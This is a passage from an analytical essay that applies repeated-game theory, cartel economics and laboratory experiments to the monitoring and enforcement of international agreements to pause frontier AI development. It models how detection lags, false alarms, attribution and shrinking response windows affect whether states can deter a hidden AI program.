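So far we have assumed that the inspectorate releases its readings on fixed dates. In practice, findings might reach governments at different times, and some might never arrive. The delayed-response strategies described earlier were for lags with a known maximum. Fudenberg and colleagues extend them by having the parties wait until everyone has probably received the news. This prevents one party from punishing a breach that the others have not heard about, since they might mistake the punishment for a new breach. The wait does not give the parties any additional evidence.

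Suppose two governments each have an independent 50 percent chance per quarter of receiving a finding they don't yet have. The probability that both have it is 88 percent after four quarters and 99 percent after eight. If they agree to respond only after eight quarters, a punishment keeps 0.98⁸, or 85 percent, of its weight, which is an acceptable reduction in a durable agreement.

Every finding must also be dated, so that the parties know which period it concerns. A report that a country carried out a prohibited training run at some point in the past would not be enough. To handle findings that arrive very late or not at all, Fudenberg and colleagues let the players announce what they have seen. If the announcements disagree, cooperation ends. The risk of disagreement has the same effect as a small chance each period that the relationship will end for some other reason, and the players can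 tolerate it if disagreement is rare enough. The method requires messages to travel much faster than findings, which seems realistic for governments with a direct channel.

These results concern whether cooperation survives a lag. Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, calculate how much of it survives when signals are noisy as well as late. In their model, a firm sells to a succession of customers who cannot see how much effort it puts into quality. The quality of each product becomes public after a random lag. If the firm is patient enough, and full cooperation is worth 1, its best average payoff is

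1 − [1/(1 + E)] × G/(q/p − 1).

Here G is what the firm gains by shirking, p is the probability of a bad product when the firm works hard, and q is that probability when it shirks. E is the expected discounted wait before any news becomes public. With no lag, E is zero and the loss matches the cost of false alarms in the running example. With a fixed lag of one period and a very patient firm, E is close to 1 and the loss is halved. The two-quarter review gives the same saving, although here each signal arrives separately, one period late.

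Variation in the lag reduces this benefit. Suppose news arrives either at once or two periods late, with equal probability. The average lag is still one period, but E falls to about 0.75 because the average wait for news of any kind is shorter. With the running example's numbers, the loss from false alarms would be 0.143 a quarter, compared with 0.125 for the fixed lag and 0.25 for no lag.

This can be reconciled with the earlier finding that an unpredictable response deters better than one on a fixed schedule. That effect comes from discounting and disappears as the parties become very patient, while Obara and Bhaskar's formula applies only to a patient firm. An inspectorate could in any case keep both advantages by visiting facilities at random times and publishing its results on fixed dates.

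### Patience under noise in the laboratory

Under a two-quarter review, the parties are supposed to overlook a single bad reading. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested whether people do something similar without being told to. They had 384 subjects at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for an average of $22 each. After each round, a pair continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Subjects learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. A partner who intended to defect was therefore seven times as likely to end up defecting as one who intended to cooperate.

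Subjects who cooperated paid a cost to give their partner a benefit 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as large. At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated 32 percent of the time. At the higher ratios, cooperation can be an equilibrium, and they cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time.

Noise made the subjects more patient with each other. In the treatments that could support cooperation, they cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with only 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors. With noise, 65 percent used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28 percent in games without errors. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing, and many returned to cooperation afterwards. In the treatments where cooperation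 was an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

This patience did not fully offset the noise. At the highest benefit ratio, subjects cooperated 78 percent of the time with no errors, 82 percent with an error rate of 1/16, and 59 percent with an error rate of 1/8. Many subjects always defected, even where this earned them little, and no strategy accounted for more than 30 percent of play in any treatment. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalog.

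Leniency also differs from a pooled review because the subjects saw each move as it happened. A player who knew that a partner punished only after two defections in a row could defect every other round and usually escape punishment. An inspectorate would close this loophole by keeping its first reading secret.

In *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) tested whether collusion depends on how often firms can change their output. Pairs of subjects acted as firms that each produced 3 or 4 units and saw only a noisy price. An extra unit from either firm lowered the expected price by 1, but noise moved the price at least that far from its expected value about 44 percent of the time, so subjects could infer little from a single price. Depending on the treatment, they could change their output every period, every second period or every third.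 Bigoni and colleagues chose the numbers so that, in theory, collusion was possible only with changes every second period.

Subjects who could not communicate rarely colluded. They chose the lower output 28, 24 and 23 percent of the time at the three intervals, and the differences were not statistically significant. Subjects who could chat before each game colluded far more often. As the theory predicts, they colluded significantly more at the middle interval than at either of the others. By contrast, in earlier experiments with perfect monitoring, cited by Bigoni and colleagues, Friedman and Oprea found that cooperation rose steadily with speed, to a median of 90 percent when subjects could respond almost continuously.

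The chat treatment is probably the better guide to an agreement between governments, because governments would negotiate before the agreement began and keep talking afterwards. In that treatment, being able to communicate still affected collusion much more than the choice of interval did.

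## Knowing who cheated and proving it to others

Most of the schemes described so far punish all parties after an alarm, so a false alarm destroys value. If the evidence points to one party, that party can compensate the others instead. The suspect loses as much as before, but the others gain what it loses.

### Compensation in place of a race

Suppose the inspectorate issues a separate reading on each of two parties, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.10 as before. A party with a bad reading transfers 12.5 to the other, the penalty that deterrence requires. A compliant party loses 0.02 × 12.5 = 0.25 per quarter on average and receives the same amount from the other side's false alarms, so its average payoff is 2, the full value of the agreement, compared with 1.75 when every alarm starts a race. A party that cheats expects 3 − 1.25 + 0.25 = 2, so it gains nothing by cheating.

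Everyone can see whether a suspect has paid, so the parties can respond to a refusal by racing permanently. Paying is worthwhile if 12.5 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which requires a quarterly δ of at least 0.926. Collective punishment with the same monitor requires a δ of at least 0.943.

States would have to agree on what a suspected cheater gives the other party. In Goldstein and Salib's joint lab, it could give up some of its share of the computing power. If a party's quarterly payoff of 2 came entirely from that share, it would lose 12.5 by giving up half the share for about 15 quarters. The total value would stay the same as long as the recipient could use the chips equally well. Letting the other party develop AI alone for a while works less well, because in the running example the suspect loses 2 a quarter and the other party gains only 1. At δ = 0.98, eight quarters of this after each alarm would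 deter cheating and yield an average payoff of about 1.9, but the head start might be impossible to undo.

### Telling one party's cheating from another's

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, worked out when this kind of compensation is possible. Their central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public signals as a deviation by the other. The strongest version of their theorem also requires that each of a player's actions produce signal probabilities that no random mixture of that player's other actions could reproduce. The folk theorem then holds for patient players even when the public signals are noisy. In the running example, the parties could get average payoffs as close to 2 as they liked.

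Almost any signal is good enough if it can take enough values. According to *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2010), a memo on the theorem, the signal needs at least as many values as any two players have actions between them. Two parties that can each comply or race have four actions between them, so an alarm that is either on or off has too few values. The memo also quotes the three economists as saying that the equilibria in Green and Porter's cartel model are inefficient only because they treat all firms alike.

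A hypothetical joint AI project with three members monitors unexplained losses from its chip shipments. Heavy losses occur in 2 percent of quarters when everyone complies and in 10 percent when any one member diverts chips. Because the losses don't reveal which member cheated, every member must be punished after an alarm, and the average payoff is at most 1.75.

Now suppose the project looks for undeclared data centers in each member's territory, with the same error rates for each member. A member with a suspicious site pays 6.25 to each of the other two, and the average payoff returns to 2. There are about three times as many false alarms as before, but they don't lower the members' average payoff. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) confirms that separate ratings like these meet the theorem's conditions for any number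 of members. A member could still defeat the scheme by hiding its program in another member's territory.

Attribution can deter cheating without being certain. Suppose every alarm about missing chips leads to an investigation that always names one of the three members, who pays the other two equal shares. When nobody has cheated, the investigation is equally likely to name any of the three. When someone has cheated, it names the cheater with probability a and each innocent member with probability (1 − a)/2. The payment needed to deter cheating is then 20/(3a − 1).

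| Chance that the investigation names a real cheater | Payment by the named member | Lowest quarterly δ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (pure guessing) | none deters, so all must race | 0.943 | 1.75 |
| 40% | 100 | 0.990 | 2 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.976 | 2 |
| 70% | 18.2 | 0.948 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.909 | 2 |

At δ = 0.98, an investigation that is right 47 percent of the time is enough. But innocent members will sometimes have to make very large payments, and a government that dislikes risk, or has to explain the payment at home, may prefer to leave the agreement.

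The theorem also assumes that the players know exactly how likely each signal is. *Folk Theorems, Second Version* finds that full efficiency cannot be achieved if incentives must also hold when those probabilities are slightly different. An AI agreement would begin with rough guesses about its error rates, so its members should expect to lose some value even with good attribution.

### How cartels compensated their members

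Harrington and Skrzypacz study a cartel whose members can see one another's sales but not one another's prices. Total demand is fixed, so a firm can gain customers only by taking them from another. Suppose two firms agree to start a price war whenever either has more than 70 percent of the market. A firm that cuts its price slightly becomes more likely to exceed 70 percent, but its rival becomes less likely to by the same amount. The chance of a price war stays the same, so the threat does not deter small price cuts. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that in such a market no punishment that treats all firms alike can keep prices above the competitive level, however patient the firms are. An AI agreement that started a race whenever either side's share of the world's chips looked too large could have the same flaw.

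Collusion becomes possible if firms that sell too much compensate those that sell too little. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme, each firm pays a fixed amount for every unit it sells, and the others share the money equally. Suppose three firms sell 90 units in total and the payment is $10 a unit. If each sells 30, the payments cancel out. If one sells 36 and the others 27 each, the first pays a net $90 and the others receive a net $45 each. Every extra unit costs a firm $15, because it pays $10 more and receives $5 less from the others, so it sets prices as if its production costs were $15 a unit higher. If the payment is large enough and the firms are patient, the cartel can sustain any price that customers are willing to pay. If a firm refuses to pay, the others return to competitive pricing permanently.

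The lysine producers' purchases from one another worked this way, and members of the citric acid, vitamin and graphite electrode cartels made similar side payments. The buyer could raise the compensation by paying an inflated price. At a 1994 lysine meeting, an Archer Daniels Midland executive said that if his company was assured of its 67,000 tons, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for."

Such schemes depend on accurate sales figures, and the citric acid producers hired an international accounting firm to audit theirs. Harrington and Skrzypacz also ask why cartels divide up sales at all, when they could assign each customer to one firm. Any sale to another firm's customer would then be a sure sign of cheating. Similarly, a ban on all frontier training outside the joint lab would be easier to enforce than a limit on how much each member may do, because any frontier training elsewhere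 would be a breach.

### Evidence that only one state has

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone sees the same signals. But an intelligence finding is private, and proving it to others may expose its source. Without proof, other governments may doubt the finding, since a state could invent one to get compensation or an excuse to resume development.

Private evidence undermines trigger strategies even when nobody lies. Suppose that two parties each receive a private reading on the other, with a 2 percent false-alarm rate, and have agreed to race after a bad reading. If A gets a bad reading and the threat of a race deters cheating, A can infer that the reading is false, as in Green and Porter's cartel. B's reading on A also has a 98 percent chance of being good, in which case B will keep complying. Starting a race would gain A 1 this quarter and lose it 1 in every later quarter, so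 A does better to ignore the reading. B can predict this and cheat without setting off a race. If the reading were public, A would expect B to race and would have reason to race too.

Small differences in what the parties see can undermine cooperation. In *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, Mailath and Morris (2006) study players whose private signals almost always agree. If an early signal can affect behavior indefinitely, as it does under the grim trigger, a player may come to believe that the others are following a different part of the plan. One government might think that an old alarm had ended the agreement, while the other had dismissed it as a glitch. Mailath and Morris prove that a wide class of such strategies stop being equilibria once the range of possible private signals is varied enough, however closely the players' signals agree.

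Strategies that depend only on the most recent signals still work when parties see slightly different evidence, because any disagreement is eventually forgotten. Mailath and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota showing that, in some prisoner's dilemmas, such short memories drastically reduce what players can sustain if they must always act alike. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, prove a folk theorem with short memories when signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's. Attribution therefore also helps parties whose evidence differs slightly.

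### Sharing private findings

The parties could instead tell one another what they have seen. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, construct equilibria in which players voluntarily report their observations after each period. Each player's report affects only how the others are treated, so nobody gains by lying. In a project with three members, for example, A's report on B could move value from B to C. Naghizadeh and Liu point out that honest reports amount to several independent public observations of each member.

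Players in this scheme have no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. According to Naghizadeh and Liu, Kandori and Matsushima can make honesty strictly better than lying when the players' observations are correlated, because each report can then be checked against the others. Two intelligence services watching the same program would probably have correlated findings.

With only two parties, there is no C. A would have a reason to invent evidence if its report made B compensate A, and to hide evidence if the report started a race. A could be trusted to report honestly if B's penalty went to nobody, for example if some of B's chips sat idle. But false alarms would then destroy value again, and the average payoff would fall back to 1.75.

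Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, shows that players can reduce this loss by delaying their reports, much as in a pooled review. With at least three players, Compte proves a folk theorem for outcomes that every player prefers to the one-shot equilibrium. Two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. Obara (2009), in *Folk theorem with communication*, extends the method to correlated observations, mostly for more than two players. Two governments that relied on delayed reports would have to withhold their findings for some time, while any hidden program continued to advance.

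Both theories concern claims that nobody can check. *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication* (Mouraviev, 2006) instead considers firms that exchange records they cannot falsify. Members of the choline chloride cartel, for example, met every six months to compare sales and checked the figures through a European trade association. In Mouraviev's model, two firms see only a noisy price, and a meeting reveals exactly how much each produced, but antitrust authorities may discover the meeting and fine them. If the fine is not too large, moderately patient firms profit most by meeting, while very patient firms can collude fully without meetings. A government deciding whether to share a secret finding faces a similar tradeoff, because it may lose its source by sharing.

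Governments can also coordinate without revealing evidence. Naghizadeh and Liu cite a study of trade agreements in which countries announce sanctions publicly. Everyone then knows that punishment has begun, even if they do not know why. This solves the coordination problem, but other countries still cannot tell whether the accusation is true.

### Formal limits on identifying a cheater

An outsider who sees every move can usually identify a lone cheater. In *Identifying the Deviator*, Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022) imagine two people who take turns reporting coin tosses. Heads moves a marker one step right and tails one step left. If both toss fair coins, the marker is certain to return to its start. If it never does, an observer can tell from the reports alone who made theirs up, because continually offsetting the honest player's tosses leaves a pattern.

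More generally, suppose n compliant players would fail some test with probability below ε. Alon and colleagues prove that if one of them deviates in any way, an observer can keep the chance of blaming an innocent player to at most 2√((n − 1)ε). With three players and ε = 0.0001, this limit is 2.8 percent. With ε = 0.02, the running example's false-alarm rate, it is 40 percent, so the guarantee is useful only for tests that honest players almost never fail.

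Attribution is harder when the players have to identify the cheater themselves from partial observations. In *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017) count a deviator as detected only when all the innocent players know who deviated, know that the others know, and so on. They prove that no algorithm can determine, for every game, whether the players have a strategy that guarantees detection. If the players can always see the overall state of the game and only one another's actions are hidden, an algorithm can decide the question and construct a strategy when one exists. Even where the general question is undecidable, attribution may still be possible in a particular agreement.

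In one of Berwanger and Ramanujam's examples, each member of a network observes only its neighbors. At least two witnesses must detect any deviation, and members who did not see it must hear about it through at least two separate routes. With a single witness, the others cannot tell a true accusation from a false one. An agreement between only the United States and China would have this problem whenever one accused the other on the basis of secret evidence.

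News of cheating also takes time to spread. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), players who detect a deviation begin exchanging messages to identify the culprit, and others join as they hear of it. If play was cooperative when they heard, they keep cooperating until the exchange ends, so the cheater continues to benefit until then.

Adding members to an agreement creates more potential witnesses, but also more parties to watch. Wolitzky (2026) shows that a group cannot cooperate if it has far too little monitoring information per member relative to the members' impatience. The requirements are much stricter if the group rewards and punishes everyone together. An earlier version, Wolitzky (2022), shows that random audits can support cooperation when each member faces the same chance of an audit every period.

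### A shared inspectorate or national intelligence

A shared inspectorate can meet the theory's requirements. It can report the same findings to every member at the same time, and findings from a particular site usually point to one member. Its accusations are harder to dismiss as inventions because it is not a rival. Random visits can cover every member equally. Shih and colleagues recommend turning governance goals into concrete claims that inspectors can check, and developing the checking methods through research that both countries trust.

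Governments can use their own intelligence to look where inspectors have no access, without the suspect's consent. The strongest theoretical support for relying on it comes from Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), who study players that can observe one another accurately if they bear a cost. Sufficiently patient players can then cooperate without any explicit communication, however high the cost is. If the United States and China could each reliably see what the other was doing, neither would have to persuade anyone else that the other had cheated. But the result assumes that a player willing to bear the cost can always observe accurately, and a government facing a well-hidden program cannot count on that.

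Inspections and intelligence work better together than alone. Inspectors who only visited declared sites would miss most hidden programs, and intelligence alone would leave the parties arguing over evidence they could not share. A government with secret evidence could instead request an inspection of a particular site without saying why. If inspectors also made random visits, the suspect could not be sure that a tip had prompted the visit.

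Suppose that intelligence produces tips at the usual rates, with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of detecting a real program, and that inspections confirm 90 percent of real programs and 1 percent of false tips. Confirmed findings then have a false-alarm rate of 0.02 percent and a detection rate of 9 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 450. Even if every confirmed finding led to a race, the average payoff would be 1.998, so the parties could do without compensation.

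If they did use compensation, the confirmed cheater would have to pay about 11.1. A government could then earn 0.11 on average from each invented tip, because inspectors would mistakenly confirm one in a hundred. The parties could remove this incentive by charging the accuser slightly more than 0.11 for every inspection that found nothing, or by sending the compensation to a third member. A suspect might refuse to admit the inspectors. Every member would see the refusal and know who was responsible, so the parties could agree in advance to treat it as a confirmed breach.

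## When a hidden program can win before it is found

Inspections prompted by intelligence could produce evidence that almost nobody would dispute, but that evidence is useless if the hidden program has already reached breakout and the other parties can no longer undo its advantage. The response window is the period in which they can discover the program and still respond in time. It is shorter than the time to breakout because responding takes time. If a program needs 12 months to reach breakout and the other parties need 2 months to restart their own development, they have to find it within 10 months.

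### What repeated-game deterrence takes for granted

The models in the earlier sections assume that the parties keep interacting after one of them cheats, that the others discover the cheating before breakout, and that their response reduces the cheater's payoff to r. These assumptions fit a cartel better than an AI agreement.

The threat of retaliation depends on future interaction, which a decisive lead in AI would end. Lipson, in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), notes that players who meet only once do best to defect. A government that expects its hidden program to win outright is in that position, even if the treaty provides for many renewals. One could therefore object that the theory of repeated games doesn't apply to AGI at all.

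The stakes in an AI agreement also differ from those in most economic agreements. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argues that states cooperate more readily when being exploited would do them little harm and exploiting others would gain them little. Lipson thinks these conditions are more common in economic affairs than in security. If so, models built for cartels will tend to make an AI agreement look easier to enforce than it is.

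The one-shot objection is correct about punishments that would come after breakout. But a cheater can lose even a one-shot game if the others find its program early enough to stop it before breakout. Deterrence then depends much more on the chance that they find it in time than on how much the cheater values later years.

Discovery also has to lead to an effective response. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Ikle distinguished military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, calls how to respond after detection the fundamental question of arms-control compliance. In an AI agreement, resuming development may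 not even restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. If the others find a program after 11 months, the cheater keeps 11 months of progress, and its payoff from the race that follows may be well above r.

### Racing a deadline

Let B, C and R be a party's total payoffs from successful cheating, joint compliance and an open race when the game is played once. Suppose the others discover a hidden program in time with probability F, and that the cheater then gets R. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

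C ≥ (1 − F)B + FR, or F ≥ (B − C)/(B − R).

This is the grim-trigger condition with F in place of the discount factor. If the running example's payoffs are totals (B = 3, C = 2 and R = 1), the chance of timely discovery must be at least 1/2.

The chance that a hidden program wins before it is found depends on both the average detection lag and how the lag varies. The table assumes a 12-month window, and its last column also assumes that the other parties detect the program at a constant rate.

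| Average detection lag | Chance of timely discovery, fixed lag | Chance of timely discovery, random lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 86% |
| 11 months | 100% | 66% |
| 13 months | 0% | 60% |
| 18 months | 0% | 49% |
| 36 months | 0% | 28% |

If a hidden program cannot win before it is found, an unpredictable detection lag always deters at least as well as a fixed lag with the same average. If the program can win first, this holds only when the average lag is longer than the time the program needs. If it needs 12 months, finding it in month 1 is no better than finding it in month 11, and month 13 is too late. Inspectors who can reliably find a program within 12 months therefore weaken deterrence by making their timing unpredictable, while slower inspectors strengthen it because they will sometimes find the program in time.

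Inspectors might be able to combine the two by visiting each site at a random date in every six-month period. No site would then go more than 12 months without a visit, and nobody could predict the next one. This would guarantee timely discovery only if inspectors knew about every site and never missed a program when they visited.

Adding discounting back into the calculation shows how much breakout changes. Suppose a cheater collects b a year until the others find its program and r afterwards, but keeps b forever if it reaches breakout first. A punishment that would have come after breakout then has no weight. With a constant detection rate μ and a window of w years, the effective discount factor is

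δₑ = [μ/(ρ + μ)] × (1 − e^(−(ρ + μ)w)).

For an average lag of 18 months, a one-year window and a discount rate of 10 percent, this is 0.47. It would be 0.87 if breakout were impossible. Even if the parties did not discount the future, it would rise only from 0.47 to 0.49, the chance of discovery within the window. The running example requires 0.5, so this agreement fails at every discount rate.

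Larger prizes require faster detection, though the requirement rises slowly. With C = 2 and R = 1, the chance of timely discovery must be at least 90 percent if B is 11 and 99 percent if B is 101. With a constant detection rate and a 12-month window, the average lag can be at most 5.2 months in the first case and 2.6 months in the second. A fixed lag shorter than the window would deter cheating for any prize, since the cheater would know it could never collect the prize.

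### Gan's model of a pause

Gan applies this logic to a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower cheats, it reaches breakout when it passes the leader's frozen frontier. At the start of the pause, this would take 12 months.

The follower needs twice as long as its six-month lag suggests because it depends heavily on the leader's discoveries, which supply 81 percent of its progress when the pause begins. As it closes the gap, it has less left to absorb and must rely on its own research. If that research proceeds at a steady speed, and u is the ratio of absorbed progress to the follower's own at the start, the catch-up time is

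lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

When the leader's discoveries supply 80 percent of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the lead. Gan's calibration differs slightly because it also lets research speed up over time.

The six-month and 12-month figures are forecasters' judgments. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

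In Gan's game, the countries first agree on a monitoring rate, m, which is the average number of findings per month that a hidden program would generate. Each pays 27m for this in advance, in the same units as its payoffs. If one country then cheats, findings arrive at random, and the other country restarts development if one arrives within the window of w months. The chance that none does is e^(−mw), so complying is worthwhile if

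C ≥ e^(−mw)B + (1 − e^(−mw))R.

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the lowest monitoring rate that deters cheating:

m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/w.

With Gan's payoffs of B = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A 12-month window then requires a detection rate of 0.032 per month. At that rate, the others would take 31 months on average to find a program and would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it in time. This is enough to deter cheating because a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the others stop it.

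The countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. After monitoring costs, complying is worth C − 27m, and neither country will sign if this is less than R, its payoff from racing without an agreement. They will therefore pay for at most (2.5 − 1.0)/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. That rate is enough to deter defection only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

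### Why the window shrinks

The window gets shorter during the pause even if both countries comply. In Gan's calibration, installed computing power keeps doubling every six months. Quadrupling it doubles a country's research capacity, so that capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts to cheat a year into the pause has the same gap to close as at the beginning, but twice the research capacity.

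| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, less than a third of the way through Plan A's five-year pause. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would leave them worse off than an open race. At month 24, each would get 0.70, compared with 1 in an open race.

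The next table shows the last month in which the countries can sustain cooperation, depending on the cost of monitoring and on how long they need to restart after a finding.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | never | never | never |

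At the baseline cost, each month of delay ends cooperation about four months sooner. With half the cost and an immediate restart, the limit is 31.8 months for a different reason. The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months, and a hidden program started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Doubling the cost makes the critical window 13.8 months, which is more time than the countries have even at the start.

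A safety program can also prolong the agreement. Suppose both countries commit to the same safety research, and this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent. The value of complying rises from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. This assumes the countries can verify the safety research at little extra cost.

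Faster growth in computing power makes the window shrink faster. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the follower's research capacity did not grow, the window would not shrink, so a cap on new chips could do more to sustain a long pause than better inspections.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* does not rely on such a cap. Instead, it has the parties deliberately enter a regime of mutually assured compute destruction, which the project adopted because of the danger from excess chips. *Additional research for Plan A* reports the criticism that the plan lets countries accumulate "dry tinder," chips that they could quickly redirect to AI development if the deal collapsed. It suggests limiting computing power instead of algorithms, which might also be easier to enforce. A reply in the discussion defends the original design by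 arguing that algorithms spread to hidden programs while chips do not.

### Closely matched rivals

In Gan's main example, the follower has a long way to go and few resources of its own. Closer rivals have less time to respond to each other. The table compares several cases at the baseline monitoring cost, with an immediate restart.

| Case | Window at the start | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
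| Follower six months behind, 81% of its progress absorbed from the leader | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Same lag, 41% absorbed | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Same lag, none absorbed, and as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months | never |
| Equal rivals, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | never |
| Equal rivals, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 months | 22.8 |

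A follower with the leader's computing power needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At the baseline cost, the countries would never agree to pay for that much monitoring. At half that cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and they could at least begin.

If the rivals are equal, any cheating immediately puts one ahead, so passing the other can't count as breakout. Gan instead assumes that breakout requires a lead equal to a certain number of months of full-speed progress, measured at the pace when the pause began. If a 12-month lead is decisive, a program launched a year into the pause needs only 7.0 months to gain it, because it starts with twice the research capacity.

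The leader could cheat too. The main example fixes the leader's breakout window at 12 months. If this window also shrinks as computing power grows, and the leader needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to break out, the follower is the first to run out of time to respond, and cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

A dominant position can also weaken an agreement by giving the other party less reason to keep it. The main example splits strategic control equally unless one country breaks out. If the leader instead gets 55 percent and the follower 45, the follower gains less by complying and more by breaking out, and cooperation ends at month 10.8. With a 60–40 split, it ends at month 2.9.

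### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

The payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative, and the dates are sensitive to them. If strategic control were worth 8 to each country instead of 4, with everything else unchanged, the critical window would be 8.9 months and cooperation would end at about month 11.

The assumed risks matter even more, and they are much milder than those in Gan's own simulation of the same scenario. There, a race begun at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for a completed 36-month pause. At those odds, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach with a race, so at first no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to race becomes credible at month 6.1, but cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. In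 a calibration where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible immediately, but the countries have so little to gain from an agreement that cooperation ends at month 0.1.

The model assumes no false alarms. Suppose instead that a complying country triggers alarms at a fifth of a cheater's rate, that every alarm starts a race, and that each review period lasts as long as the window. Deterrence at the start then requires that a cheater trigger 0.040 alarms a month instead of 0.032, and the chance of a race by mistake in the first year is 9 percent. The critical window rises to about 9.5 months, so cooperation ends at about month 9, lasting half as long as in Gan's example.

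The model also assumes that a timely response wipes out all of the cheater's progress. Suppose instead that a discovered cheater's payoff rises linearly from R, if the others find its program at once, to B, if they find it at the end of the window. Deterring cheating at the start then takes 0.068 findings a month, more than twice as many as before. Since the countries will pay for only 0.056, they never reach an agreement. This change does more damage than any of the others, and it seems realistic.

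Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. For example, overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats for the whole 36 months overtakes the leader's paused capabilities, but its research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Overtaking therefore counts as breakout only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain something lasting. If breakout meant reaching that milestone first, the hidden program would fail even if undetected.

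Gan also assumes the hidden program can use the follower's normal research capacity, which keeps growing throughout the pause. A program that had to stay hidden would probably have far fewer chips and more trouble getting more, especially if inspectors were counting new ones. Its window would be longer and shrink more slowly. But the model's starting point may be too favorable. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* includes a warning that hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to accelerate AI research.

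Gan solves the game for one review period at a time, but notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier because the countries would have more to lose. Renewals would help less than in a cartel if a decisive lead were permanent, because a longer future would then raise the value of winning as well as the value of complying. If all three payoffs grew in proportion, the required chance of timely discovery would stay at 32 percent. The countries would be willing to pay more for monitoring, but they would also have to pay for longer.

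An agreement to stop may be hard to restore after a breach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that develop a technology whose progress risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. But when one firm stops, the other learns of it only after a random lag and keeps advancing in the meantime, so the danger continues. If the average lag is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, as it eventually must. If detection is fast enough and the firms' payoffs meet a further condition, they always stop in finite time.

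Stopping is irreversible in that model, so the model does not describe a pause that can break down and resume. It does suggest that states would need good monitoring after an agreement collapses as well as before, so that each could see when the other was ready to stop. But faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh find that it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

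### Less time to weigh the evidence

In the earlier models, parties could reduce false alarms by pooling readings or inspecting a site before they reacted. With a response window, they have to fit these checks into the time before breakout.

By Gan's numbers, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and the critical window is 6.89 months, so the countries have at most 5.1 months to confirm a finding, decide what to do and complete a restart. A year later they have 1.7 months, and at month 18 about six days. A cautious procedure that works in the first year could therefore take too long in the second, making the agreement unenforceable.

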